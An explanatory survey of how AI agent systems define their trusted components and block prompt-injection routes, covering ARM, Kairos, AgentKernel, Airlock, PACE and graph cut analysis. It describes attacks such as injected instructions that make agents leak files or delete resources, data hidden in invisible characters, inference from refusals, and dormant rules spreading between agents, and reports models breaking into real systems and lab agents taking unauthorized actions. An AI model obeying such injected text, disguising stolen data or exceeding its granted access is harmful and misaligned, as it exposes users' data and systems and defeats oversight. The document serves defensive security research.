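A Level C grade also doesn't mean that an attack worked. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to an official release of Amazon Q, a coding agent, telling it to delete local files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. Matsuoka grades this case C too, because the malicious release was real. Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version, which closed the attacker's way into the release but didn't address what the agent itself had permission to delete.

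### Edges that nobody drew

Reruns and incident reports can confirm or rule out an edge that an analyst has thought of. Leaving a real edge out of the graph is a more serious mistake than including a false one, because nobody tests the missing edge.

Anthropic disclosed an example on July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The prompts said that the test environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it connected. A graph based on the prompts would have omitted the edge from the environment to the internet, which an engineer could have found by trying to open a connection.

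*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a less obvious kind of missing edge, which starts at an action the system refused. Suppose hostile text tells the office assistant to read a confidential personnel file, and a security check blocks the attempt, so no data from the file reaches the model. If the error is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the model can still infer that the file exists. The assistant can then put that fact in an email to the attacker.

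Chinaei calls this causality laundering, and defines it by four conditions:

- The system refuses an action.
- A later action has an effect that someone else can observe.
- No data returned by a tool connects the two.
- The later action would have been different without the refusal.

Blocking F→C makes the office assistant's formula for a leak false, but the formula has no term for what the refusal reveals. One refusal may reveal only one yes-or-no answer, but an attacker can try many files. Ten attempts can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers.

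Chinaei's solution is the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program of about 910 lines that checks each tool call before it runs. ARM keeps a graph of the session and adds a node whenever it refuses a call. It then draws a "counterfactual edge" from that node to the next call, and blocks any call reachable from a refusal along such an edge. ARM adds the edge because the refusal may have influenced the next call, and it can't observe the model's reasoning to check. Despite the edge's name, ARM doesn't rerun the agent without the refusal to test for that influence.

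Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. One used a refusal, another passed untrusted data through an intermediate tool, and the third mixed trusted and untrusted fields in one record. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all. Each check took less than a millisecond.

The tests didn't involve a language model, and Chinaei built the simpler version for this comparison. The tests show that a graph with these edges can represent the attacks, but not how often real agents leak information this way. In the refusal test, ARM blocked the first call because the file's path matched a list of sensitive locations. It would have done so whether or not the file existed, so the refusal revealed only information about the rules. A check can limit the leak by giving the same answer for a forbidden file and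 a missing one.

ARM's rule about the next call is also crude because it can block a harmless call that follows a refusal. Chinaei acknowledges that it can also miss an attacker who waits or passes the information through several steps. The published algorithm seems to have a worse problem. When ARM blocks the call after a refusal, the blocked call also counts as a refusal, so the next call gets a counterfactual edge too. If the software follows the algorithm literally, one refusal would block every later call in the session. The test attack ends after the second call, so it can't show whether this happens.

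Ahad and colleagues found direct evidence that refusals affect what happens next. In their live test of AttriGuard under conflicting text, the agent completed the authorized task after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorized actions. AttriGuard also wrongly blocked nine authorized actions, and the user never got the authorized result in any of those cases. In the version they tested, a refusal could also switch off the next security check. Of 168 privileged calls in the defended runs, 18 skipped that check, all of them right after AttriGuard had replaced a whole set of tool results with empty ones. Two of the 18 led to the unauthorized outcome. Ahad and colleagues traced this edge from a refusal to a privileged action by examining AttriGuard's code and the records of its runs.

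## Which components have to be trusted, and is the model one of them?

Nothing in the office assistant checks the messages it sends or the commands it runs. If a stranger's email asks for a private file, the leak happens unless the model ignores the request. Under Lampson's definition, the model is therefore part of the assistant's trusted computing base (TCB). To remove it from the TCB, the developer needs another component that blocks the leak even when the model does what the attacker wants; calling the model untrusted isn't enough.

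Researchers disagree about what that component should be and whether a language model can be part of it. Some of the disagreement disappears once each design's trusted components are matched to the property the design is supposed to protect.

### Useful answers and unauthorized actions

*SoK* defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security, and lists four groups:

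- the model's weights and the system prompt
- the software that executes tools, including sandboxes and the validators that check each call
- the storage for secrets and the service that issues credentials
- the pipeline that indexes the organization's own documents, and the stores that hold them

User input, outside content and tool results are not in the TCB. But the same section calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs, and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives. Together, these statements seem to make the system's security depend on a component that may follow an attacker's instructions.

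The two statements are compatible if they refer to different properties. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want to protect several things, including private data, the machine the agent runs on and the integrity of the agent's behavior. For the office assistant, two possible properties are:

- **Useful answers.** When the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the summary is accurate.
- **No unauthorized action.** The assistant never sends a message to an address the user hasn't approved.

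The model has to be trusted for the first property because it writes the summary. A simple check can't verify the summary, because doing so would require understanding the mail. The indexing pipeline also has to be trusted, because a planted document can lead to a false answer.

A short program between C and S can enforce the second property by comparing each recipient with a list of approved addresses. It rejects any address not on the list, whatever the model's weights or system prompt contain. The model is then outside the TCB for this property, just as the scheduling software in Lampson's elevator is outside the TCB for safety. The TCB instead includes the program, the list and everything they depend on.

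*SoK* proposes something similar as a direction for research. Developers would verify the software that executes actions and treat the model as an "untrusted proposer". The verification would treat the model's output as arbitrary, so a successful proof would cover anything the model could write. It would also cover a model with tampered weights, since such a model can still only propose actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect long tasks to be a problem, because the number of possible states grows too quickly to check.

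Other properties are harder to guarantee without trusting the model. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anna a summary of a project. Anna's address is on the list of permitted recipients, but the model chooses the words and could include a colleague's salary from a private file. To guarantee that Anna learns only what she should, the developer must either trust the model or add a component that controls which data can go into the message.

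### Language models as judges

An agent's own model can be outside the TCB while other models are inside it. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an "operating system" for agents in which the agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters. Its threat model defines the TCB as a registry that issues signed identities to agents, a local kernel that holds the keys and runs the checks, the three adapters, the cryptography, and eBPF. eBPF is a part of Linux that lets small programs inside the operating system watch and block what other programs do. The threat model explicitly places the agent and its model outside the TCB.

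In their discussion of limitations, Zou and colleagues add two language-model classifiers to the TCB. A "semantic firewall" checks incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent, and a validator checks whether a proposed action fits the user's goal. They call this a weakness because nobody has established how well the classifiers withstand attacks in this role. They also acknowledge that the TCB is large and that they haven't minimized it. They have not yet measured the system's speed and security under realistic conditions.

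The two classifiers matter to different degrees, as the path of a tool call shows:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with lists of forbidden actions, the tool's declared permissions and the agent's own limits.
2. If the rules find the call ambiguous or especially consequential, they pass it to the validator, which may ask a human to confirm.
3. Before the tool starts, a privileged program loads a list of permitted files and network addresses into the operating system. The list also applies to any process the tool starts.
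4. After the tool has run, AgentKernel compares what happened with the agent's plan.

If the firewall misses an injection, the model may propose a harmful call, but the first three steps still apply to that call. If the validator makes a mistake in step 2, the call goes ahead. Step 3 may not stop it, because it enforces a list that the rules and the validator produce together. The remaining protection is a signed maximum set of permissions for each agent, which neither classifier can extend. If the office assistant's maximum lets it send mail to anyone, a mistake by the validator could be enough to cause a leak.

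### A check that works 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on components like this validator. Traditional TCBs consist of parts that behave predictably, such as the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. Nobody would want to build a defense on that feature if it worked only most of the time.

There are three arguments against a probabilistic trusted computing base. First, a monitor that correctly denies 99% of unauthorized requests still lets through 1%, which attackers can exploit. Second, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can formally verify some conventional software. Third, because language models work in a continuous space, attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but get past the model.

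The first problem gets worse with repetition. If a check catches 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a check catches 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of getting at least one through passes 50% on the 69th attempt. Catching 99.9% raises that to the 693rd attempt, which may not help much when an attempt is just an email.

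Real attempts are rarely independent. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the formula predicts. Once they find a wording that reliably works, the check will stop almost none of their later attempts.

Christodorescu and colleagues think building provable defenses on a probabilistic TCB is "perhaps impossible". They recommend correcting the model with deterministic information from outside it. Their example is SkillFence, a defense for voice assistants that uses the user's browsing history and installed apps to correct the assistant's mistakes in understanding speech.

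Fallible checks can still be useful. Christodorescu and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of defense, including work on the model. What matters is how a developer combines a fallible judge with a fixed rule. Let D be the set of actions the rule permits, and J the set of actions the judge approves. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- **Both must agree.** The system allows D ∩ J. The judge can only remove actions, so even an attacker who fools it every time gets nothing outside D.
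- **Either is enough.** The system allows D ∪ J. The judge can add actions that the rule doesn't permit, so it has to be trusted for all of them.

Suppose the office assistant's rule permits mail only to the user's 50 contacts, and a judge that catches 99% of attacks reviews each message. An attacker who wants data sent to any other address will fail even after a million attempts. But an attacker who has taken over a contact's account can get past the rule, leaving only the judge as a defense. After 100 independent attempts, this attacker again has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once.

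*Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) uses a classifier in the first way. Agent libOS is software that lets agents acquire new skills and tools without gaining new permissions. Its optional classifier can send a request to a human or veto the automatic approval of a low-risk read, but it can't return "allow" or supply a missing permission. If it misses a problem, a low-risk read might go ahead without human review, but only if all the fixed checks have passed.

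### Kairos and the boundary around the agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) leaves every language model out of the trusted computing base, at least for the property it guarantees. Kairos runs the whole agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, rather than relying on tool-call checks, because an agent can write a script that opens a network connection without calling a network tool. A tool call and a script look the same from outside the machine, since both produce file operations or network requests.

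The agent can affect the outside world through only three channels: one to the user's working folder, one to the network, and a control channel that brings in the task and carries back the answer. A monitor on the host computer watches all three. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. Hempel and colleagues assume that everything inside the microVM may be hostile. They also assume that there are no other channels, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model provider isn't working with the attacker.

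When the agent tries to write a file or send a request, Kairos handles it like this:

1. The monitor receives the write or request before anything outside the microVM changes.
2. If one of the operator's rules forbids it, the monitor refuses.
3. Otherwise, the monitor checks two things. The values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a web address, must come from a source the operator trusts. Any private data must also be cleared for its destination. If both conditions hold, the monitor releases the action.
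4. If either condition fails, the monitor defers the decision. It puts a file write in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see. It holds back a request that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue.
5. An "oracle", which can be a person or a language model, looks at the user's task, the deferred actions, the origin of their values and what the agent has done. It then releases or refuses each deferred action.
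6. If the oracle releases an action, the monitor carries it out. If the oracle refuses, the monitor discards the action and tells the agent.

If the agent needs the result of a request before it can continue, as when it reads a web page, the oracle has to decide on the request before it goes out.

Waiting lets the oracle see what a suspicious action leads to. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor defers the write. When the agent later commits some code, the script tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The monitor refuses that request, and the oracle then discards the script, which was never in the user's real folder.

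Kairos gives three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused.

Hempel and colleagues call this property confinement. Under their assumptions, it holds whatever the agent's model does and whatever the oracle decides. But if the oracle approved every deferred action, an attacker's message could go out without breaking any of the three guarantees. Releasing only the right actions is a separate property, which they call authorization. They don't guarantee it, but they test how often it fails.

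Authorization also requires trusting the operator's policy to be correct and the oracle to decide deferred actions correctly. The oracle reads text that the attacker may have written, so an injection could target it too. Kairos limits the damage by not letting the oracle overturn a refusal and by treating an unreadable answer as a refusal.

Even the agent's model has to be partly trusted for authorization. Kairos recognizes private data by looking for matching text, so Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent won't deliberately disguise that data. The earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disguised stolen data by encoding it in invisible characters. Suppose the user gives the office assistant a supplier's address and asks it to answer the supplier's email, which contains an instruction to include encoded private figures in the reply. The monitor would find a trusted recipient and no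 recognizable private data, so it would release the reply.

### What the Kairos tests measured

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, where the agent can't know in advance which actions it will need. In AutoDojo, an automated attacker rewrites its injections over six rounds.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeed, no defense | Attacks that succeed, Kairos | Tasks completed without attacks, no defense | Tasks completed without attacks, Kairos |
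|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The no-defense figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications. In AgentDyn's attack runs, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defense. Later steps in those tasks sometimes depended on an action that Kairos was still holding back.

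GPT-4.1 served as the oracle in these tests. To measure its contribution, Hempel and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with a strict version of Kairos that refused every action it would otherwise have deferred to the oracle. About as many attacks succeeded as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks in runs without attacks, half as many as with the oracle. This suggests that on this benchmark the security came from the fixed policy, and that the oracle mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. The policy released 83% of actions in ordinary runs and 72% under attack without consulting the oracle.

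The oracle looks less reliable on AutoDojo. The attacks that still worked there targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. The automated attacker could see only whether each attack succeeded, so someone who knew how the oracle worked could probably succeed more than 8.8% of the time.

None of these tests involved the actual boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that passed the name and arguments of each simulated tool call to the monitor. A real boundary would show the monitor only file operations and network requests, so it would probably have to leave more decisions to the oracle. A separate test of the real channels measured only the delay, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.

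Confinement doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves, so it also covers a backdoored model or an ordinary mistake. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents took unauthorized actions during testing, so an escalation route can start without an outside attacker. To include this risk in the office assistant's graph, an analyst would have to treat C as a starting point alongside E and W. The shortest route to a privileged action would then be a single edge, C→S or C→X, which checks on incoming mail and web pages would not block.

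Kairos doesn't cover harm from the text of the agent's answer, which reaches the user through the control channel. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, an image in Copilot's answer carried data out through the browser. If an app outside the microVM displays the answer and loads images from it automatically, the developer has to trust the app too.

### Long and short lists of trusted components

A short list of trusted components doesn't always mean a small TCB. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) lists only five for PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a user's own computer: a ledger that limits how much each agent can do, a component that checks permissions, another that checks the format of each report, the event log, and a component that produces proofs about the log. Zhang separately assumes that the hardware works and the cryptography is sound.

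Lampson's definition also includes everything these five components depend on. PunkGo is an ordinary program, which Zhang tested on Windows 11 with its log in an SQLite database. Someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, change the database and rebuild the log. Zhang's threat model excludes such attackers, so the user has to trust the operating system, the database software and anyone with administrator rights.

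The list also omits the person who approves actions. PunkGo can hold an action until a person approves it, but the approval screen belongs to the client software, which Zhang treats as untrusted. If malware changed what the screen showed, the person could approve an action they had never seen. To guarantee that a person knowingly approved each held action, the developer would have to trust both the person and the screen.

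PunkGo and Kairos also protect different properties. Zhang calls PunkGo a "committer, not an executor", because agents carry out their actions themselves and then report them. PunkGo checks whether an agent had permission for the reported action and whether the report has the right format, but not whether the report is true. In one test, Zhang changed a recorded event directly in the database, and the proof for that event failed, as it should. But if the office assistant sent out a private file without reporting it, the log would contain no trace of the message. The model is therefore outside the TCB for preventing secret changes to the record, but it is inside the TCB for preventing unauthorized actions by the assistant, unless other software restricts what the assistant can do.

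Agent libOS has a much longer list of trusted components. Yingqi Zhang includes the system's own code, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, the software that connects agents to outside services, and the database administrator. The graphical interface and the packages it depends on are also included when the interface is turned on, as is the human operator whenever Agent libOS accepts that person's approval.

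The length of the list shows how hard it is to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze completely, since few developers could check an entire operating system and a Python interpreter. The length doesn't make Agent libOS less secure than PunkGo, which also depends on an operating system and a database.

A human approver is a fallible check too. If a person catches 99% of harmful requests, the chance of missing at least one in 100 independent harmful requests is the same 63%. Agent libOS limits the effect of a mistake by also requiring that the agent have permission for the operation, stay within the limits of its task and have enough of its resource budget left. Human approval can't replace any of these conditions. But when an agent has permission to do something harmful, the human's decision can still determine whether it happens.

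Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases, across 33 scripted tasks. The tasks followed fixed plans instead of a live model's decisions. The results show that the checks worked as intended in these cases, but not how often they would fail against an attacker looking for a gap.

The table compares the five trusted sets. The last column gives examples of what else each design depends on.

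| Design | Declared TCB | Language models in the TCB | Property | Also has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK*'s reference design | Model weights and system prompt, tool execution, secret storage, document indexing | The agent's model | Security in general | Operating system and hardware |
| AgentKernel | Identity registry, kernel, adapters, eBPF, cryptography, two classifiers | Two judges, but not the agent's model | Actions stay within the agent's permissions and fit the user's goal | The rest of the operating system, and whoever writes the policies |
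| Kairos | Isolation layer, monitor, host | None for confinement | Nothing leaves the microVM unless the monitor releases it | Model provider; for authorization, also the policy, the oracle and partly the agent's model |
| Agent libOS | Its own runtime, Python, storage, operating system, service connections, approving human and others | None | Agents don't gain authority by acquiring new skills or tools | Hardware |
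| PunkGo | Five parts of its kernel | None | Nobody can secretly change the record of reported actions | Operating system, database, administrator and hardware |

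## How is the smallest trusted set worked out from the graph?

AgentKernel, Kairos and similar systems each declare their own trusted computing base (TCB). An analyst can also derive a TCB from a threat graph. The analyst first finds a cut set, a set of edges or nodes whose removal leaves no escalation route, and then lists everything that has to work for the checks at those edges or nodes to hold.

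### Cutting the office assistant's graph

In the office assistant, every route from incoming mail (E) or a web page (W) to sending mail (S) or running a command (X) passes through the model with its context (C), so a defender can put checks on either side of the model. Cutting an edge here means blocking all harmful traffic on it, though harmless traffic may still pass.

| Cut | Edges | Size |
|---|---|---|
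| Entry side | E→C, W→C, R→C | 3 |
| Entry side, if memory is already poisoned | E→C, W→C, R→C, M→C | 4 |
| Exit side | C→S, C→X | 2 |

The defender could cut E→R instead of R→C, but only if the retrieval store (R) doesn't already contain a hostile message. The first row leaves out M→C because only the model writes to memory (M), and no hostile text reaches the model. If an attacker planted a note in memory before the checks were added, memory is also an untrusted source and the defender has to cut M→C as well, but the exit cut stays the same.

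Any cut of this graph must remove at least two edges. The routes E→C→S and W→C→X have no edge in common, so removing a single edge leaves at least one of them open. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, generalizes this argument: the size of the smallest edge cut equals the largest number of routes that share no edges. Fast algorithms can find a smallest cut in large graphs, even when some edges are harder to cut than others.

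Of the three cuts in the table, only the exit cut also covers trouble that starts in the model itself.

Counting nodes instead of edges gives a different answer. Removing C breaks every route, so the smallest node cut has one member, the model. The calculation is correct, but the result is useless as advice because there is no assistant without C, and keeping C as the point of defense means trusting the model to stop the attack. The analyst therefore has to exclude from the cut any component that can't enforce a rule. One way is to split each node into an "in" half and an "out" half, joined by an edge whose weight reflects how burdensome a check at that node would be. If the analyst sets the model's weight to infinity, the algorithm will avoid the model whenever another cut exists.

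Suppose the developer sends every tool call through a reference monitor, K. The edges C→S and C→X become C→K, K→S and K→X, and K alone is a cut of size one. The drop from two to one overstates the gain, because K still needs one rule for mail and another for commands, but the developer now has only one checkpoint to protect from tampering. That gain depends on the graph showing every exit. If a browser loads images from the assistant's answers, as in EchoLeak, data can leave without passing through K, and the smallest cut has two members again.

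### From the cut to the trusted set

A cut shows where a check has to go, but the TCB also includes whatever the check needs to work. If K blocked every call, it would need little more than its own code and a way to stop the agent from bypassing it. But a useful assistant has to send some mail, and each condition K checks before allowing a call adds components to the TCB.

The following procedure doesn't come from a published paper. It applies Lampson's rule about dependence to the members of a cut:

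1. State the property, and find a cut made only of components that can enforce it.
2. Put those components in a set T.
3. For each member of T, add every component whose failure could stop that member from protecting the property.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds nothing new.
5. Check whether a stranger's text, or a command the agent runs, could change or mislead any member of T. If so, add that connection to the graph and start again.

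In mathematical terms, T is the closure of the cut under dependence. Suppose the property is that the assistant never sends mail to an address the user hasn't approved. K allows an address if the user typed it in the request, and otherwise asks the user. The procedure then gives this set:

| Member of T | What could go wrong if it failed |
|---|---|
| K | It could let any message through |
| K's policy | A wrong rule could allow any address |
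| Provenance labels, which record where data came from, and the code that assigns them | An address from a stranger's email could pass for one the user typed |
| Credential store | An agent that obtained the mail password could send mail without K |
| Sandbox around X | A command could connect to a mail server directly |
| Operating system | A command could escape the sandbox or alter K |
| The user and the approval screen | The user could approve the wrong address |

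A cut of size one gives a trusted set with seven entries. Unlike the TCB in *SoK*, this set excludes the model's weights, the system prompt and the document index, because none of them can change which recipients K allows. This holds only if ordinary code assigns the labels. If the developer used the model to decide whether the user had typed an address, step 3 would add the model to T.

Step 5 catches weaknesses like the editable settings file in Amp. If a command run through X can rewrite K's policy, the policy is trusted but open to attack. The approval screen has a similar problem, since the model may write the explanation that the user reads before deciding. Showing the actual address from the call that K is holding makes it harder for the model to mislead the user.

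Published designs include some of the same parts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes Trinity, a design whose TCB contains a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that connect to tools, and an append-only log. None of these parts may use a language model. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, also includes a trusted command channel that distinguishes what the user typed from pasted text and tool output. The office assistant needs such a channel too, because a user might paste a stranger's message that contains an address.

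Neither list mentions the operating system, but Yingqi Zhang's list for Agent libOS does. Zhang also points out that some MCP servers run as ordinary programs under the host's account, so without further isolation, a developer who installs one is trusting it with everything that account can do.

To make T smaller, a developer can take out one member at a time and ask whether the property would still hold. Zou and colleagues ask whether AgentKernel could drop the language model that validates actions if the fixed rules and operating system restrictions were expressive enough, but they haven't answered it yet. In the office assistant, refusing all exceptions would remove the approval screen from T, but it would also block some legitimate messages.

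The smallest cut doesn't always lead to the smallest T. If the only concern is that private files might leak, the developer can cut F→C by not giving the assistant access to the files. That cut has one member, like K, but T then contains little more than the operating system's file permissions.

### Cut sets for combined conditions

The office assistant's formula for a leak through S in a single session was:

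Leak = (E→C or W→C or (E→R and R→C)) and F→C and C→S

The formula has four minimal cut sets, meaning cut sets that no longer work if any member is removed: {F→C}, {C→S}, {E→C, W→C, E→R} and {E→C, W→C, R→C}. The first two are also the smallest, with one member each, while the last two have three each.

Matsuoka derives cut sets in this way for Order 66, the scenario in which a later message activates a dormant destructive rule in many agents. The attack always needs six core conditions:

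- A malicious rule is present in the system.
- The rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- Something activates it.
- The agent has the authority to act.
- A valuable target is within the reach of that authority.
- Detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

It must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways. The rule may arrive in a common release, such as a model or an add-on, before a widely sent trigger activates it. It may get into agents' memory or settings after release, again followed by a trigger. Or infected agents may pass it to one another, like a worm. If "core" stands for all six conditions, the whole attack is:

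Attack = core and (((release or seeding) and trigger reach) or worm)

A defender can make the formula false by making any one of the six core conditions false, which gives six cut sets with one member each. If all six hold, the defender has to make the part in the outer brackets false by stopping the worm and also stopping either the trigger's spread or both ways of planting the rule. The other two minimal cut sets are {trigger reach, worm} and {release, seeding, worm}. The last set includes both release and seeding because scanning new releases for hidden rules, for example, doesn't catch rules planted later.

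Some of the eight are more practical than others. Matsuoka notes that eliminating the rule, its persistence or its activation requires judgments about meaning or origin that may be incomplete, whereas software outside the model can strictly limit an agent's authority, its targets and the spread between agents. The office assistant's cut excludes the model for the same reason. A shorter list of permissions helps only if something other than the model enforces it. Protected backups also count as a cut here. They prevent the first deletion from becoming a lasting loss across all the agents, but they don't undo it.

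Agents that work together may have to exchange messages, so a defender may be able to reduce the worm's spread but not stop it. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers for two classes of agent, networked and isolated. On average, each infected networked agent infects 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, and each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either class alone, the infection would die out because each infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own class on average. When the infection can also pass between the classes, it grows by about 9% per generation.

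If a and d are the numbers within each class and b and c the numbers between classes, with a and d below 1, the infection grows when:

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is greater than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. A defender can reverse the inequality by reducing traffic between the classes, without blocking all of it. The infection should then die out, although the agents it reached first could still do damage.

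### When one control blocks several edges

The fast algorithms assume that the defender must block each edge separately. In practice, one control often blocks several edges. For instance, patching a flaw removes every attack-graph step that exploits it. The defender then wants the fewest controls that together block every attack route, regardless of how many edges they remove.

This version is much harder. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) is the standard reference for the result that choosing the smallest set of exploits to block is NP-complete. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty using set cover, a classic puzzle that gives a list of items and several groups of them, and asks for the fewest groups that together include every item. To turn this into a cut problem, each item becomes an attack route, and each group becomes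 a control that blocks the routes of its items. The smallest set of controls that blocks every route then corresponds to the fewest groups that include every item.

A small example shows why an obvious shortcut fails. Suppose there are six routes and three controls:

- The first control blocks routes 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- The second blocks routes 1, 2 and 5.
- The third blocks routes 3, 4 and 6.

A defender who always picks the control that blocks the most remaining routes will start with the first control and then need the second and third as well, even though those two would have been enough. With n routes, this method can need up to about ln n times as many controls as the best solution. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio.

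If trusting a component lets the developer block a certain group of edges, finding the smallest TCB is the same problem as finding the fewest controls. Dependencies make it even harder, because two checks may share an operating system but need different label stores. However, a single agent usually has few enough components for brute force. With 20 candidates, a computer can test all of the roughly one million possible sets.

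Zhan and colleagues also identify a common case that is easy to solve. When the controls at each agent are nested or don't overlap at all, an ordinary minimum cut on a slightly larger graph gives the exact answer. For example, pausing an agent blocks everything that holding all its immediate outside actions blocks and more, and holding those actions blocks everything that revoking one of its credentials does. A credential shared by several agents breaks this pattern. If there are up to 12 such exceptions, Zhan and colleagues' software tries every combination of them, solving an easy problem for each. If there are more, it uses a general optimization program.

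### Airlock: cutting a system while it runs

Zhan and colleagues' Airlock system applies these cuts after something has gone wrong. It manages groups of agents that work on several machines and may already have read one another's bad output. Stopping only the agent that produced the output would leave running any others that had read it, and stopping every agent would lose good work.

A privileged program on each machine checks every agent's messages and outside actions, and records what each agent has read. A parent agent can pass on only permissions that it holds itself. When an alert identifies a bad output, Airlock proceeds roughly as follows:

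1. It traces forward through the records to find every agent that the bad output has influenced.
2. It draws a graph of the work still in progress, with the affected agents as sources and the actions that operators want to protect as the end points.
3. It finds the cheapest set of controls that separates the two, where the cost is an estimate of the healthy work each control would stop.
4. It applies those controls. If time is short or a protected action is still exposed, it also puts a temporary hold on everything leaving the affected part of the graph.
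5. Once every machine confirms that the controls are in force, it releases the holds it no longer needs.

Step 3 has to take time into account, because a command to revoke a permission may arrive too late. Airlock gives a control credit for cutting an edge only if:

current time + planning allowance + delay to that machine < earliest time the edge could be used

By default, the allowance is 50 milliseconds and the delay is 400. A command due to switch on a lamp in 300 milliseconds would be too soon for a new control, so Airlock would have to look for another cut. These delays are only predictions, and the slowest confirmations took about 2.3 seconds, so step 5 waits for actual confirmation.

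Zhan and colleagues compared the minimum cut with full quarantine, Airlock's simpler default, which pauses every affected agent. In 54 test runs, neither method let a harmful action through after the alert. Quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work that was at risk and the minimum cut kept 100%, but across matched runs the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The difference was much clearer in ten runs where the fault spread aggressively, with quarantine keeping 54% and the minimum cut 100%.

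Having precise controls to choose from mattered more than using the exact cut. In the 54 runs, picking controls one at a time protected the actions as well as the exact cut did and also kept a median of 100% of the work. Deadlines made a difference only when commands were slow. With a four-second delay, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, compared with none for the normal version.

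In a separate test with real lamps and language models, a false calendar entry led agents to prepare meeting rooms wrongly. Across six combinations of models, neither quarantine nor the minimum cut allowed a wrong lamp command or announcement after the alert. When the main planning agent had read the false entry, quarantine stopped the user's assistant from answering at all, while the minimum cut let it continue, and it answered five of six questions correctly.

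A cut protects only the actions that operators have marked. In another smart-home test, a corrupted schedule entered the assistant's memory before the alert. The minimum cut stopped all the bad lamp commands, but the assistant still gave an average of about 33 answers based on the corrupted schedule, and none of its answers about the schedule were correct.

Airlock also relies on the alert to identify the right source. When an alert identified only a symptom, Airlock sometimes missed agents on other branches that had read the same bad output. In a stress test with 63 agents, the central coordinator fell so far behind that only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alert.

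Airlock's threat model includes agents that follow an injected instruction, but not agents that try to defeat Airlock itself. Zhan and colleagues list the operating system, the program on each machine, the message broker, the coordinator and the gateway for outside actions as the trusted computing base (TCB). The smart-home cut revoked a single permission, but the trusted code includes about 19,000 lines in the program on each machine and about 6,700 in the coordinator.

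### PACE: a cut for every tool call

Airlock has to search for a cut across many agents. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes one before every tool call, where the problem is almost trivial. It keeps a graph of where a session's data came from and adds the proposed call to it. If the call could have a harmful effect, PACE looks for the minimum cut that separates that effect from private data and from anything a stranger may have influenced.

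Earlier calls have already happened, so PACE can cut only the edges of the current one. Each dangerous path has to end in the same way, going from an argument to the tool and from the tool to its effect. That leaves two choices, and PACE takes the cheaper:

cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, total cost of cutting every affected argument)

Suppose the office assistant is about to send a message whose recipient came from the user but whose subject and text came from a stranger's email. PACE can either block the message or remove both the subject and the text, because removing only one leaves a path open.

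The second choice, replacing an argument, is rarely available. It cuts the connection only if the replacement reveals nothing about the original, including its length, and the developer declares that the model would have made the call whatever the argument said. By default, PACE assumes that the model might not have. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues recorded 5,842 calls for which PACE proposed a cut. PACE never made the cut by changing arguments, so the minimum cut amounted to blocking the call.

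Blocking every such call would make an agent nearly useless, so PACE has a second check, the authority check, which works out from the user's request what the agent is allowed to do and compares the call's effects with that. In the strict version of PACE, a call must pass both checks, and Li and colleagues prove that no path recorded in the graph stays open. In the looser version they tested, a call that fails the path check still goes ahead if it passes the authority check. The path then stays open, so the proof does not cover this version.

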